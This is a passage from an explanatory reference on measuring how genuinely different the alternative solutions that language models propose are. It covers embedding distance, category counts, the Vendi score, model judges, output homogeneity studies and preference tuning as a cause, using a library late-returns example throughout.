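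The opposite happens with the suspension after a third notice. It works by deterrence, so it is as far from a text message as the tree allows. But a threat doesn't help a borrower who works past closing time any more than a reminder does. In software, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) similarly found that apparently different logical errors could still cause correlated failures, because some special cases are difficult for several parts of a solution. Closing time is such a case for the library, and any option that still requires the borrower to bring the book to the front desk will have the same problem.

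A text message that also gives the location of the nearest return box combines two ideas already proposed, so it adds no branch to the top of the tree. But some borrowers forget the due date and also can't come during opening hours. Neither a text nor a box alone works for them, but the combination may. Almeida and colleagues' pairs of programs couldn't do this, because a pair can't get an input right if both members get it wrong. Combining the text with an email would do much less, because it only helps people who miss one message and see the other.

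Option F, extra copies, can succeed where the text fails, because a novel with forty reservations keeps people waiting for months even when every borrower returns it on time. But neither test can settle whether F is a good answer until somebody decides which problem the library has.

Designers call this kind of move "problem reframing". *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an office where employees complain about slow lifts. Faster lifts would be unsafe, but if the problem is the boredom of waiting, the owner can improve the waiting area.

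One study tested whether a language model helps people reframe problems. Each of 280 people with design experience got one of three problems, such as how a growing office can keep its tradition of eating lunch together. Some worked alone. The others used GPT-4o, then a leading model, in one of three ways: they pressed a button for ready-made reframings, chatted with the model freely, or followed a nine-step process with its help. Everyone submitted two reframings and picked the better one. Fifteen designers who understood reframing well rated the chosen reframings for novelty and usefulness without knowing how they had been produced.

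The ratings did not differ significantly between people who had used the model and people who hadn't, or between any of the four groups. Of the 218 who had used it, 93 reported trouble building on its ideas, most often because the ideas weren't novel.

Shin and colleagues conclude that there is no benefit, a stronger claim than their title makes. They planned their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. They also excluded people who were told to use the model but didn't, which may have made the groups less comparable. Each person submitted only their favourite reframing, so the study can't show whether the model widened the range people considered. The study used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and a stronger model might do better.

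They also report that the model widened the gap between experts and novices. Among people who used it, experts' reframings were 12.5% more novel than novices', while the gap among people who worked alone wasn't significant. But only 62 people worked alone, and a gap is harder to detect in a small group. To show that the model widened the gap, they would have had to compare the two gaps directly.

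The study is about designers working with a model, so it doesn't show how often an assistant would come up with F by itself. But it suggests that users can't rely on an assistant to question the problem well.

### Different for what?

Almeida and colleagues could tell exactly when two programs failed together because every program had the same specification and the same tests. They note that other tests might still have given other results. The librarian's request had no specification beyond the words "genuinely different".

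Whether the email is genuinely different from the text depends on its purpose. It is the plainest variant on the list, but if the librarian's real fear is that half the phone numbers on file are out of date, it is a good fallback because it fails for a different reason from a text. For the borrower who works late, it is no different from a text.

Any two options differ for some purpose, so this standard would be too lenient if the assistant could choose the purpose after writing the list. Once the user has stated a purpose, the assistant has little room to do this. Suppose the librarian asks, "Many of our late borrowers work until after we close. What could we do besides texting them?" That rules out four reminders, however varied their channels, and the suspension too. If the librarian adds that there is no money for new books, that rules out F as well.

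Often the user can't be so precise, and may be asking for alternatives because nobody knows why the books are late. It helps to say that in the request too. The librarian could ask for one option for each likely cause, such as forgetting, slow reading or awkward opening hours. A list that splits at the top of the tree is then the right kind, because it is more likely to contain something for the true cause. For the same reason, it makes sense to judge answers to a bare request for "different" solutions by mechanism. But this is a default for when the user hasn't explained the purpose. If the librarian mentions the old phone numbers, the assistant should suggest the email.

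## How automatic measures score difference

A person can sort six options by mechanism in a minute or two, but researchers who compare thousands of lists need a program. Their results depend a good deal on which measure they use. The usual measures are the distance between embeddings, a count of categories, the Vendi score, and the judgment of a person or another language model.

### Average distance between embeddings

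Think of an embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a text, as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Programs usually compare two texts by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The distance is 1 minus the cosine. For $n$ options with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the score is the average distance over all pairs:

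$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\bigr)$$

If three options have similarities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, their distances are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, and the list scores 0.5.

The typical error is to mistake wording for content. Deng and colleagues give two pairs of ideas from their work on fitness products. One person suggested eating more fruit and vegetables every day, and another suggested plenty of fruit every day and named four kinds. The ideas are nearly the same, but their similarity is only 0.37. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both from a language model, have a similarity of 0.71, largely because the model gave each of them sensors, tracking and a companion app. (One could object that this similarity is real. The two products train different things, but the same idea makes both of them "smart".)

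A measure's sensitivity to wording matters most in comparisons between people and models, because people phrase one idea in many ways while a model tends to phrase different ideas alike. Deng and colleagues suspect that earlier studies exaggerated the human–model gap for this reason, but their own check only partly supports this. They scored the same pools of 100 ideas in five ways and divided each gap by the spread of the scores. The result was 16.4 on one embedding measure and 4.6 on another, compared with 5.0 to 6.8 on three measures based on categories.

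Different embedding models also capture different features of a text. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares essays that people and language models wrote on the same topics. With an embedding model built for meaning, the average distance is 0.825 for people and 0.824 for language models. With one built for style, it is 0.348 for people and 0.089 for language models. Both results can be right, since the language models may cover the same content as people in a much more uniform style.

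Averaging causes another error, which a better embedding wouldn't fix. If four options lie on a line from 0 to 1, with two at each end, the average distance between pairs is 0.67. If they lie at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the average drops to 0.56, although the list now has four distinct options instead of two. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives a larger example with sixteen points in a square. Their average distance is 0.91, the highest possible, when four are at each corner, and 0.71 when they are spread over the square. An assistant could likewise get a high average by proposing three near-identical reminders and three near-identical return boxes.

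Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding measures on sets of 10,000 items. They varied the number of categories in a set, how evenly the items filled them, or how far apart the categories were, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly by diversity. They advise against average distance, the most common measure in this field, because its correlation with the correct ranking was about half as high on Wikipedia sentences as on simulated data. Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings, did best on the Wikipedia sentences, with an average correlation of 0.88 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. However, individual measures could do much better or worse with a different embedding model, and results from sets of 10,000 sentences may not hold for a list of six options.

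### Counting categories

Deng and colleagues prefer to sort ideas into categories along three dimensions: industry context (such as strength or recovery), psychological need (such as fun or convenience) and product form (such as an app or a wearable). Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the ideas freely and merged its labels into 21 themes. The researchers revised these into 28 categories, and GPT-4o then gave every idea one category per dimension.

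In their worked example, one idea falls under cardio and endurance, progress and mastery, and subscription or coaching. The other falls under strength and muscle, progress and mastery, and smart equipment. The pair covers five categories, because the two ideas share a psychological need. It covers two combinations of categories, one for each idea. The distance between the ideas is the number of dimensions on which they differ,

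$$d(a,b) = \sum_{m=1}^{3} \mathbf{1}[a_m \neq b_m],$$

which is 2 out of a possible 3. A longer list gets the average of this distance over all its pairs.

If the ideas are sorted correctly, differences in wording no longer affect the score. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the same ideas, they chose the same category 76.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.704, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed least about psychological needs. This is decent consistency, but two models can agree on the wrong category.

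The typical error comes from the categories. Whoever defines them decides in advance which differences the measure can detect, and here all differences between categories count equally. The difference between a wearable and an app counts as much as the difference between strength training and mental wellbeing, whereas Shah and colleagues' tree gives larger differences more weight. Category counts also have a maximum. The 99 people in the study together covered all 28 categories, so a more inventive group could not have scored higher on this count. Counting combinations of categories leaves more room, since 810 are possible.

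### The Vendi score

Ecologists measure diversity with an effective number of species, which accounts for how common each species is. A wood with 99 oaks and one birch contains two species but is hardly more diverse than a wood of only oaks, so its effective number is 1.06. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) extends this number to items that are partly alike.

The calculation starts with a table $K$ that holds the similarity of every pair of items, with 1 for identical items and 0 for wholly different ones. Dividing the table by the number of items $n$ and computing its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ gives a set of numbers that add up to 1. The score is

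$$VS = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr).$$

Take three options, of which two are identical and the third is wholly different:

$$\frac{K}{3} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \tfrac23,\ \tfrac13,\ 0$$

$$VS = \exp\bigl(-\tfrac23 \ln \tfrac23 - \tfrac13 \ln \tfrac13\bigr) \approx 1.89$$

In a case this simple, the eigenvalues are each idea's share of the list, two thirds and one third. The score is below 2 because the shares are unequal. If a fourth option repeated the third, the shares would be equal and the score would be exactly 2.

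The Vendi score is easier to read than an average distance. It runs from 1, when all the items are identical, to $n$, when $n$ items have nothing in common. When a large collection goes from two equally common kinds to four and then eight, the score doubles each time, while the expected distance between two random items rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875.

The score depends entirely on the similarities in the table. Suppose three options are different smart devices, but each pair has an embedding similarity of 0.7, about the same as the kettlebell and the jump rope. The eigenvalues are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score is again 1.89. The same score can therefore come from three distinct products or from a list that contains a duplicate. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports a version of the score for 73 websites, which is 12.0 when the comparison covers the full page and 16.3 when it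 covers only the shallowest crop.

Friedman and Dieng let the user choose the similarity measure, so an experimenter could enter 1 for each pair of options that share a mechanism and 0 for each pair that don't. The six library options would then score 4.76, a little under five because the email and the second text share a mechanism. But somebody still has to do the hard part of deciding which options share a mechanism.

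The Vendi score can also fall when items move further apart, though it should rise. Mironov and Prokhorenkova place three items on a circle, at angles of 0, 0.6 and 2.0 radians. When they move the third item 0.1 radians further from both others, the score falls from 1.941 to 1.916. Part of the reason is that the cosine, used here as the similarity, turns negative beyond a right angle. On a circle the Vendi score depends only on the squares of the similarities, so a similarity of −0.5 counts the same as 0.5. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) reports the same kind of drop with a similarity that never goes below zero.

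Mironov and Prokhorenkova set three requirements for a diversity measure. The score should rise whenever a distance grows, rise when something new replaces a duplicate, and never jump after a tiny change. None of the established measures they examined meets all three. They constructed two that do, but the computing time grows very quickly with the size of the collection. This is hardly a problem for a short list of options. One of the two measures finds the largest product of distances at each subset size and adds these products up, so for six options it has only 57 subsets of two or more to consider.

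### Asking a judge

The remaining approach is to ask somebody whether two answers differ. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new names doesn't count as different. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and used 1,000 of them to train a small model to make the same decision.

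Their program then sorts a model's answers into equivalence classes, groups of answers that are interchangeable for the user. It takes the answers one at a time and compares each with a random member of every existing class. The answer joins the first class that matches, or starts a new one if none does. $\text{distinct}_k$ is the number of classes among $k$ answers.

This procedure assumes that two solutions that match a third also match each other, which isn't always true. A text message that names the nearest return box could match both an ordinary text message and an ordinary return box. If it comes last, the program has already put the other two in separate classes, so it counts two classes. If it comes first, the program may put all three in one class.

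Zhang and colleagues gave 1,100 open-ended prompts to 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 and collected ten separate answers per prompt from each model. On average, GPT-4o's ten answers fell into 2.88 classes and Claude 3 Opus's into 2.04. Smaller models often gave more varied answers than larger ones in the same family. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the smallest model averaged 5.66 classes and the largest 3.03.

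Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts themselves, as a human baseline. They all worked or studied at one university, so a more mixed group would probably have given more varied answers. Even so, three leading models gave fewer distinct answers than these eight people. Rewording the prompt or telling the model to be unique helped only slightly. Asking for a different answer while the earlier ones stayed in the conversation brought the models roughly up to the human baseline. That is encouraging for the librarian, although it is much easier to give varied answers to "Tell me a riddle" than to a request for a plan for late books.

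On the 100 pairs that Zhang and colleagues had held back, their classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time, or 71% according to their appendix. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) tested it independently in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. Eleven people marked 105 pairs of GPT-4o's answers as the same or meaningfully different, and the researchers compared the majority vote with several automatic measures. They also gave the language models that served as judges a description of the difference that matters for the task. For design problems, this was a different solution strategy, which is close to what this reference calls a mechanism.

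| Measure | Correlation with people, all tasks | Correlation with people, design problems |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Guided language-model judges (three models) | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.83 to 1.00 |

The guided judges clearly did best, and their agreement with people didn't come from both following the same rule, because the people hadn't seen the descriptions. But the column for design problems is based on only 15 pairs. Some of the answers also came from prompts that asked for exactly the kind of difference being judged, which may have made the pairs easier to tell apart than options in a typical list.

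Embeddings do better at distinguishing high diversity from low. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) uses an older test in which people had labelled sets of texts as high or low in diversity. Sentence embeddings reached a rank correlation of 0.80 with those labels and separated the two groups with about 90% accuracy. An average over many lists may therefore be informative even when the score for a single list is not.

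The same caution applies to some model judges. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) compares a judge with human raters on 18 prompts and describes their results as highly correlated. The judge and the raters favoured the same training method on nearly every prompt, but the 18 pairs of scores in the published table have a correlation of only about 0.41, so the judge was a poor guide to how large the difference was on any one prompt.

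Jain and colleagues note that model judges also don't capture how unsure people are. They cite research on position bias, in which the verdict depends on which answer comes first. Running each comparison in both orders at least exposes this bias.

Human ratings of diversity are imperfect too. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) cites Tevet and Berant's finding that people often confuse diversity with quality when judging it. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports a possible example. Raters gave one method's stories 1.79 out of 5 for quality and 2.95 for diversity, a lower relative standing on diversity than the automatic score gave them. If poor quality lowers diversity ratings, people might rate the suspension after one late return as less different than it is because it's a bad idea.

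### Distance from the user's solution

All these scores compare the options with each other, not with the librarian's plan, so a list can score well even if every option stays close to the text message.

Suppose the plan is to text the borrower on the due date, and the assistant offers three options. One replaces the text with an email, another sends the text three days earlier, and the third sends it to everyone in the household. Each option differs from the plan in one of three features (channel, timing and recipient), but any two options differ in two features, because each changes a feature that the other keeps. By this count, the options are twice as far from each other as from the plan, even though all three are reminders.

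The opposite happens too. Return boxes at six different places are all far from a text message and very close to each other. So the distance from the user's solution $u$ needs a score of its own:

$$D_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x_i, u)$$

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes "diversity", which is how much a model varies its outputs, from "novelty", which is how far an output departs from existing or conventional solutions. Novelty scores often correlated weakly or even negatively with the other scores, so a high diversity score is not evidence of novelty.

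*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how far a new computer program is from a baseline solution. It adds the embedding distance between the two programs to the share of four-character sequences they don't have in common. The second measure penalises lightly edited copies. *CreativeBench* then multiplies the sum by a correctness score, and the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.78 with experts' rankings.

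The method would need changes before it could score the librarian's list. It counts character sequences, so it would score a reworded idea as a different one. Differences in style would also make every option look far from the plan, whatever it proposes, because the librarian typed a hasty sentence and the assistant writes in tidy paragraphs. An experimenter could first have a model rewrite the plan in the assistant's style, or could compare only the mechanisms.

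Even a sound distance needs the control condition, since the assistant might have offered the same options without seeing the plan.

### Difference that is worth having

Answers can easily differ without being good. Hou and colleagues point out that random words would score very well on novelty and diversity, and Friedman and Dieng say that the Vendi score needs to be used with a quality measure. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the small Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers, 6.74 out of ten, but it fell behind GPT-4o once they took quality into account.

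Their combined score is called utility. It assumes a user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability $p$, which they set at 0.8. An answer counts only if it starts a new class, so the utility of $k$ answers is a weighted average in which later answers weigh less:

$$U = \frac{n_1 u_1 + p\, n_2 u_2 + p^2\, n_3 u_3 + \dots + p^{k-1}\, n_k u_k}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1}}$$

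Here $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 for a new class and 0 for a repeat. Suppose the assistant offers an email (quality 8), a second text (8) and a return box (6). The second text is in the same class as the email, so it adds nothing, and the list scores $(8 + 0 + 0.64 \times 6)/2.44 \approx 4.9$. Moving the return box to second place raises the score to about 5.2, because the user is more likely to reach the second answer than the third.

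Whether more variety appears to lower quality also depends on the measures. Jain and colleagues found a large trade-off in GPT-4o's answers when they measured variety by vocabulary and quality by a general-purpose scoring model. The trade-off was negligible when they used measures suited to each task.

The table scores the six library options against the plan, "Text borrowers a reminder". The first score is the share of words that the option and the plan don't have in common, ignoring word endings. The others are judgements, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. Option F counts as a new mechanism because it addresses a different problem.

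| Option | Distance by words | New mechanism | Worth choosing | New and worth choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: email instead of text | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B: two texts instead of one | 0.89 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: automatic renewal | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: return boxes at stations | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E: suspension after one late return | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F: more copies | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
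| Average | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Word overlap places the email and the suspension equally far from the plan, and a second text message further away than either, even though the email and the second text message use the same mechanism as the plan. Word overlap is the crudest measure in this section, and an embedding would probably place the second text message nearer the plan, but the fruit example shows a milder form of the same error.

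The last column has to combine the two judgements for each option before averaging, as Wang and colleagues do with correctness and novelty. In a reply that contains only A, B and E, a third of the options have a new mechanism and two thirds are worth choosing. Multiplying these averages gives 0.22, which looks like modest success. Combining the judgements for each option first gives 0, because the two options worth choosing are variants and the one with a new mechanism is a strawman.

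## Sameness when no example is shown

An assistant that has never seen the librarian's plan may still fill its list with reminders. This sameness is called homogeneity, and experimenters measure it in the control condition, where they show no plan. Fixation is the change in the assistant's answers when they add the plan. A model can have either without the other. It may give every librarian the same six options whether or not it sees a plan, or it may vary its options widely between conversations until it sees a plan and copies it.

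A model's answers can be unusual and still be identical, as they would be if it proposed a trained eagle in every conversation about the falling egg.

### GPT-4's design concepts

Ma, Grandi and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Produce Diverse Design Concepts?*, compared 4,000 concepts from GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, with ideas that paid online workers wrote in 2019, before chatbots could have helped them. The five briefs were for a travel exercise device, a powder spreader, a new way to measure time, a milk frother and a towel folder. For each brief, GPT-4 wrote 50 concepts under each of 16 conditions, eight with different combinations of randomness settings and eight with different styles of prompt. The workers wrote 100 ideas per brief.

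The people's ideas were more diverse than GPT-4's under every combination of settings and, on average, under every style of prompt. Raising the temperature had no consistent effect, and OpenAI's default settings gave the most varied concepts. Asking for "diverse" solutions produced slightly less diversity than asking for "creative" ones. The prompt that helped most told GPT-4 to expand each finished concept with more detail and reasoning. Since the scores came from embeddings, part of that gain may come from changes in the text around the same ideas.

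The study is weak evidence about homogeneity in particular. GPT-4 mostly wrote its concepts five at a time in one long conversation, so its input for each new batch included all the earlier ones. One style of prompt also included three human examples. The human ideas came from many different people, so some of the gap could exist because GPT-4's earlier ideas influenced its later ones.

### Programs that solve the same problem

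In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) avoid this problem by asking for each program separately. They also try to measure differences in algorithm, the closest thing a program has to a mechanism.

To find problems that people had solved in different ways, they started with a collection of programming-contest problems with 1.73 million correct C++ programs. After they removed duplicates and problems with few solutions, 9,193 problems remained, with an average of 176 correct programs each. Having a language model compare every pair would have cost too much, so they worked in two stages. In the first stage, they measured similarity with two cheaper methods, a graph of how a program's steps depend on each other and an embedding made for code. With each method, they started from a central program and kept adding the one furthest from those already chosen, until another addition made little difference.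 They also added five random programs, which left a median of 19 per problem.

In the second stage, two language models judged whether the algorithms in the three least similar pairs for each problem really differed, and a third model broke ties. One of the two judges, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then labelled the chosen programs by paradigm (the general approach), technique and data structure. For one problem, the first program is greedy, which means it makes the best-looking choice at each step. The second uses dynamic programming, which solves smaller versions of the problem and combines the results. The finished benchmark has 7,623 problems, 1,000 of them for testing. In 428 of the test problems, the two chosen programs follow different paradigms.

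Each of 24 models then wrote 50 programs for every test problem. Jangra and Muresan measured the diversity of the correct programs with the Vendi score, the effective number of different items, using a code embedding they had trained on the judges' verdicts. Human programs scored 14.27, and those from the highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84. When the comparison was limited to problems the model could solve and used equal numbers of human and model programs, the scores were 13.29 and 4.18, so the model's programs were about 31% as diverse as the human ones.

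The meaning of these scores depends on whether the embedding detects algorithms or only coding style. Jangra and Muresan tested it on hand-made pairs of programs. Pairs that used the same algorithm but were written differently were 0.13 apart on average, and pairs that used different algorithms were 0.35 apart. In the main experiment, Gemini's programs were 0.175 apart on average, and human programs were 0.374 apart. A typical pair from Gemini therefore looks more like a rewrite of the same algorithm, while a typical human pair looks more like two different algorithms. However, the test had only 23 pairs, all in Python.

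The comparison may also favour people, because the benchmark consists of problems that people had solved in clearly different ways. Each problem's human pool averages only 27 of the many available programs. If the first stage of selection shaped that pool, it is more varied than 27 programs picked at random would be.

Jangra and Muresan then tried to get more variety out of three models. The table compares results for the strongest, Gemma 4 31B, with those for people on the same problems, using equal numbers of programs.

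| How the model wrote its programs | Model | People | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, temperature 0.2 | 3.42 | 13.18 | 26% |
| Separately, temperature 0.8 | 4.14 | 13.15 | 31% |
| Separately, temperature 1.2 | 4.58 | 13.16 | 35% |
| In chains of five, each told to differ from the ones before | 8.83 | 13.31 | 66% |

Telling the model to use a fundamentally different approach from its previous answers increased diversity far more than raising the temperature did. With this instruction, the model's programs were 70.5% as diverse as human programs on the 412 problems for which the model and humans each had at least 25 correct programs.

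Jangra and Muresan also tested whether a model could use an approach that it usually doesn't use. For each problem, they identified which of the two chosen human approaches was the model's default, then named one approach in the prompt. Naming the default raised its use from 91.5% to 93.8%, while naming the other approach raised its use from 15.4% to 34.7%.

They conclude that the missing strategies are "latent rather than absent". A model that more than doubles its use of an approach when someone names it must already have had some ability to use it. Gemma 4 31B also found many of the approaches without being told them. On problems where the two human programs followed different paradigms, ten programs written separately covered both approaches 28.2% of the time. When the ten programs came from chains in which each had to differ, they covered both 60.8% of the time, compared with 46.6% when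 the prompt named the approaches.

Rewording a request can help a user only if the missing strategy is latent in the model rather than absent. The evidence for latency is partial, since the models used a neglected approach only about a third of the time even when the prompt named it. Where the two human programs differed only in data structure, Gemma's best result was 23.3%, against 79.6% for other human programs. Coverage also counts only correct programs, so it doesn't distinguish an approach that a model tried and got wrong from one it never tried.

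The choice of models also limits the result. Of the 24, 22 are open models with at most 34 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the other two are Gemini models from Google's fast and cheap Flash line. Jangra and Muresan used stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only as judges. The experiments on getting more variety used three of the open models. So the 70.5% is the best result for a mid-sized open model, and the strongest assistants could do better or worse.

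### Asking a different assistant

Users who get a dull list may gain less than they expect by taking the same question to another company's assistant. In Jangra and Muresan's experiment, pooling programs from all 24 models gave a score of 6.69, below the 8.83 that Gemma reached alone when told to differ. The models also tended to use whichever of the two approaches was more popular among people (a correlation of 0.695), so adding models mostly added more of the popular approach.

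In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report similar overlap in answers to ordinary requests. They took 100 open-ended questions from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, used several of the same phrases to describe a line of iPhone cases. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

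The effect is real but smaller than the raw similarity scores suggest. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from the original study in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that two answers to the same question typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. For example, a metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief share a topic, a length and a tone. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-question pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

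Newer models still show this sameness. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on twelve topics. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, and 80.5% of the metaphors for time used a river.

Neither study has a human comparison, so it is unknown whether people would do better. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and a group of people might choose it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

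### Conventional ideas in the egg task

*The paradox of creativity in generative AI* (Desdevises, 2025) compared ideas from GPT-4o and 47 people for keeping a dropped egg from breaking. No example was shown, and GPT-4o did the task in 12 separate conversations. In a typical conversation, 80.2% of its ideas used one of the three usual approaches: damping the shock, protecting the egg or slowing its fall. The figure for people was 71.4%, and the difference wasn't significant.

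A second comparison, against the average of eight earlier studies, did find GPT-4o significantly more conventional (76.2% versus 72.1%). But this test used 50 averages that Desdevises resampled from the same 12 conversations. Resampling adds no new conversations, so the result looks more certain than it is. The safer reading is that GPT-4o was about as conventional as people.

GPT-4o's lists covered six of the task's ten categories, while people's covered four. But GPT-4o listed about 30 ideas to a person's seven, which gave it many more chances to reach a new category, so its wider coverage doesn't mean that each idea was more adventurous. The model also rated its conventional and unconventional ideas as almost equally creative (5.22 and 5.27 out of 7). Desdevises suspects that asking such a model to favour original ideas won't help much if it can't identify them.

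The egg task measures how conventional a list is, which is only part of homogeneity. Two lists could both be 80% conventional and share no ideas. Each list also came from a single conversation, as in Ma and colleagues' study, so early ideas could influence later ones.

### Where the sameness comes from

Deng and colleagues' explanation begins with a model learning one distribution from everyone's text, where a crowd has many different minds. Averaging alone can't explain why a model's answers are more alike than a crowd's, however. Let $p(m)$ be the share of people who would propose mechanism $m$ first. The chance that two random people propose the same mechanism is

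$$\sum_m p(m)^2.$$

If half would propose reminders, 30% renewals and 20% return boxes, this is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A model that had learned these shares exactly, and drew from them once in each conversation, would also repeat itself 38% of the time. For its answers to be more alike than the crowd's, something has to make the common mechanisms even more common. (The text people publish might already be narrower than what they would think of themselves, which would have the same effect.)

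Learning from limited data can make a model less varied, even if nobody rewards typical answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with thousands of small models trained on artificial languages whose true diversity was known. In one setting, most of the models were less diverse than the language they had learned, although those trained on the least data were more diverse. Large models trained on real text may behave differently.

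More direct evidence points to post-training as a cause. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Kirk and co-authors, who found that training a model on human preferences makes its output less diverse than training it to reproduce example answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a similar result by Liu, in which training on examples preserved diversity and a common form of preference tuning lowered it. After that tuning, between 40% and 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test set got answers that all had the same meaning. That range is a poor guide to the librarian's case, because TruthfulQA checks whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and a model should keep giving the same answer when a question has a true one.

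Preference tuning might have this effect partly because people tend to prefer text that feels familiar. The same paper credits Jiayi Zhang and co-authors with identifying this "typicality bias" as a root cause. If raters slightly favour the familiar option among equally good ones, training pushes every reply towards it.

The familiar option can also take over when raters have no such bias, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) argues mathematically. In the standard form of preference tuning, the trained model produces reply $y$ with probability

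$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $r(y)$ is the score that stands for people's preferences, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose raters prefer a reminder to a return box 70% of the time. In the usual scoring model, the two scores then differ by $\ln(70/30)$. If the model previously proposed each equally often and $\beta = 1$, it will now propose the reminder 70% of the time, which matches the raters.

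But if the model previously proposed the reminder 80% of the time, the odds become 4 × 7/3, or about 9.3 to 1, and the reminder's share rises to 90%. With an even start and $\beta = 0.1$, the share exceeds 99.9%. The model then almost never proposes the return box, although nearly a third of the raters' choices favoured it. The 2024 paper shows that this can happen even when the scores represent human preferences perfectly. The size of the effect in a real assistant depends on $\beta$ and the model's earlier habits, neither of which can be derived from the argument.

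Rewards for correctness are the third proposed cause. Jangra and Muresan cite Le Bronnec and co-authors, who used a plagiarism detector to compare programs and found that training for correctness alone often leads a model to repeat implementations. For example, a model might write 80 programs with one algorithm, of which 90% pass, and 20 with another, of which 60% pass. That gives 72 correct programs of the first kind and 12 of the second. If developers retrain the model on its correct programs, the first algorithm's share rises from 80% to 86%, and another round raises it again, even though the reward never penalises the second algorithm.

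This could contribute to the gap in Jangra and Muresan's results, but they compared finished models rather than the same model before and after such training. It is a less likely cause of the librarian's reminders, since no automatic test can mark a plan for late books as correct. It would affect those plans only if a habit of settling on one approach carried over from programming to advice.

None of this fully explains why different companies' models agree. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and training on text written by other models, but leave the question open.

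### Whether to call it design fixation

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, propose the term "GenAI design fixation" for a model's restricted exploration of possible designs. In their account, people fixate on preconceived ideas, while a model's fixation comes mainly from imbalances in its training data, though the algorithm's design and the user's prompt can add to it.

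Sameness can reasonably be called design fixation even when no example is shown, because the term covers known solutions as well as shown ones, and a model learns many solutions in training. Psychologists already count the three usual approaches to the egg task as fixation when nobody has seen an example. *Switching Perspectives* (Bordas, Le Masson and Weil, 2025) also uses the term this way, reporting that generative AI tools increased the number of ideas in the egg task but didn't prevent the fixation effect.

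Chen and colleagues' own experiment shows the problem with such a broad term. Ten novice designers created office chairs with ChatGPT and Midjourney, an image generator. One designer asked for a soft, cosy chair on the theme of "cloud" and kept getting descriptions suited to a sleek technology office, apparently because the word also refers to computing. That repetition seems to come from the training data. But only three of the ten designers asked ChatGPT for ideas outright. The others started with their own, so some of the repetition in the 96 finished designs may have come from the designers.

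The comparison with 105 award-winning chairs doesn't separate these causes. Chen and colleagues found that 78.2% of the descriptive words in the award winners' vocabulary were unique to that collection, compared with 67.4% for ChatGPT's. The two collections share 86 words, so the one with the larger vocabulary was bound to have the higher percentage. The award descriptions also came from many different writers.

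"Design fixation" fairly describes how such lists look, but the remedy depends on whether the similarity comes from the user's chair or from the chairs in the model's training data. Reserving "homogeneity" for the second case makes the two harder to confuse.

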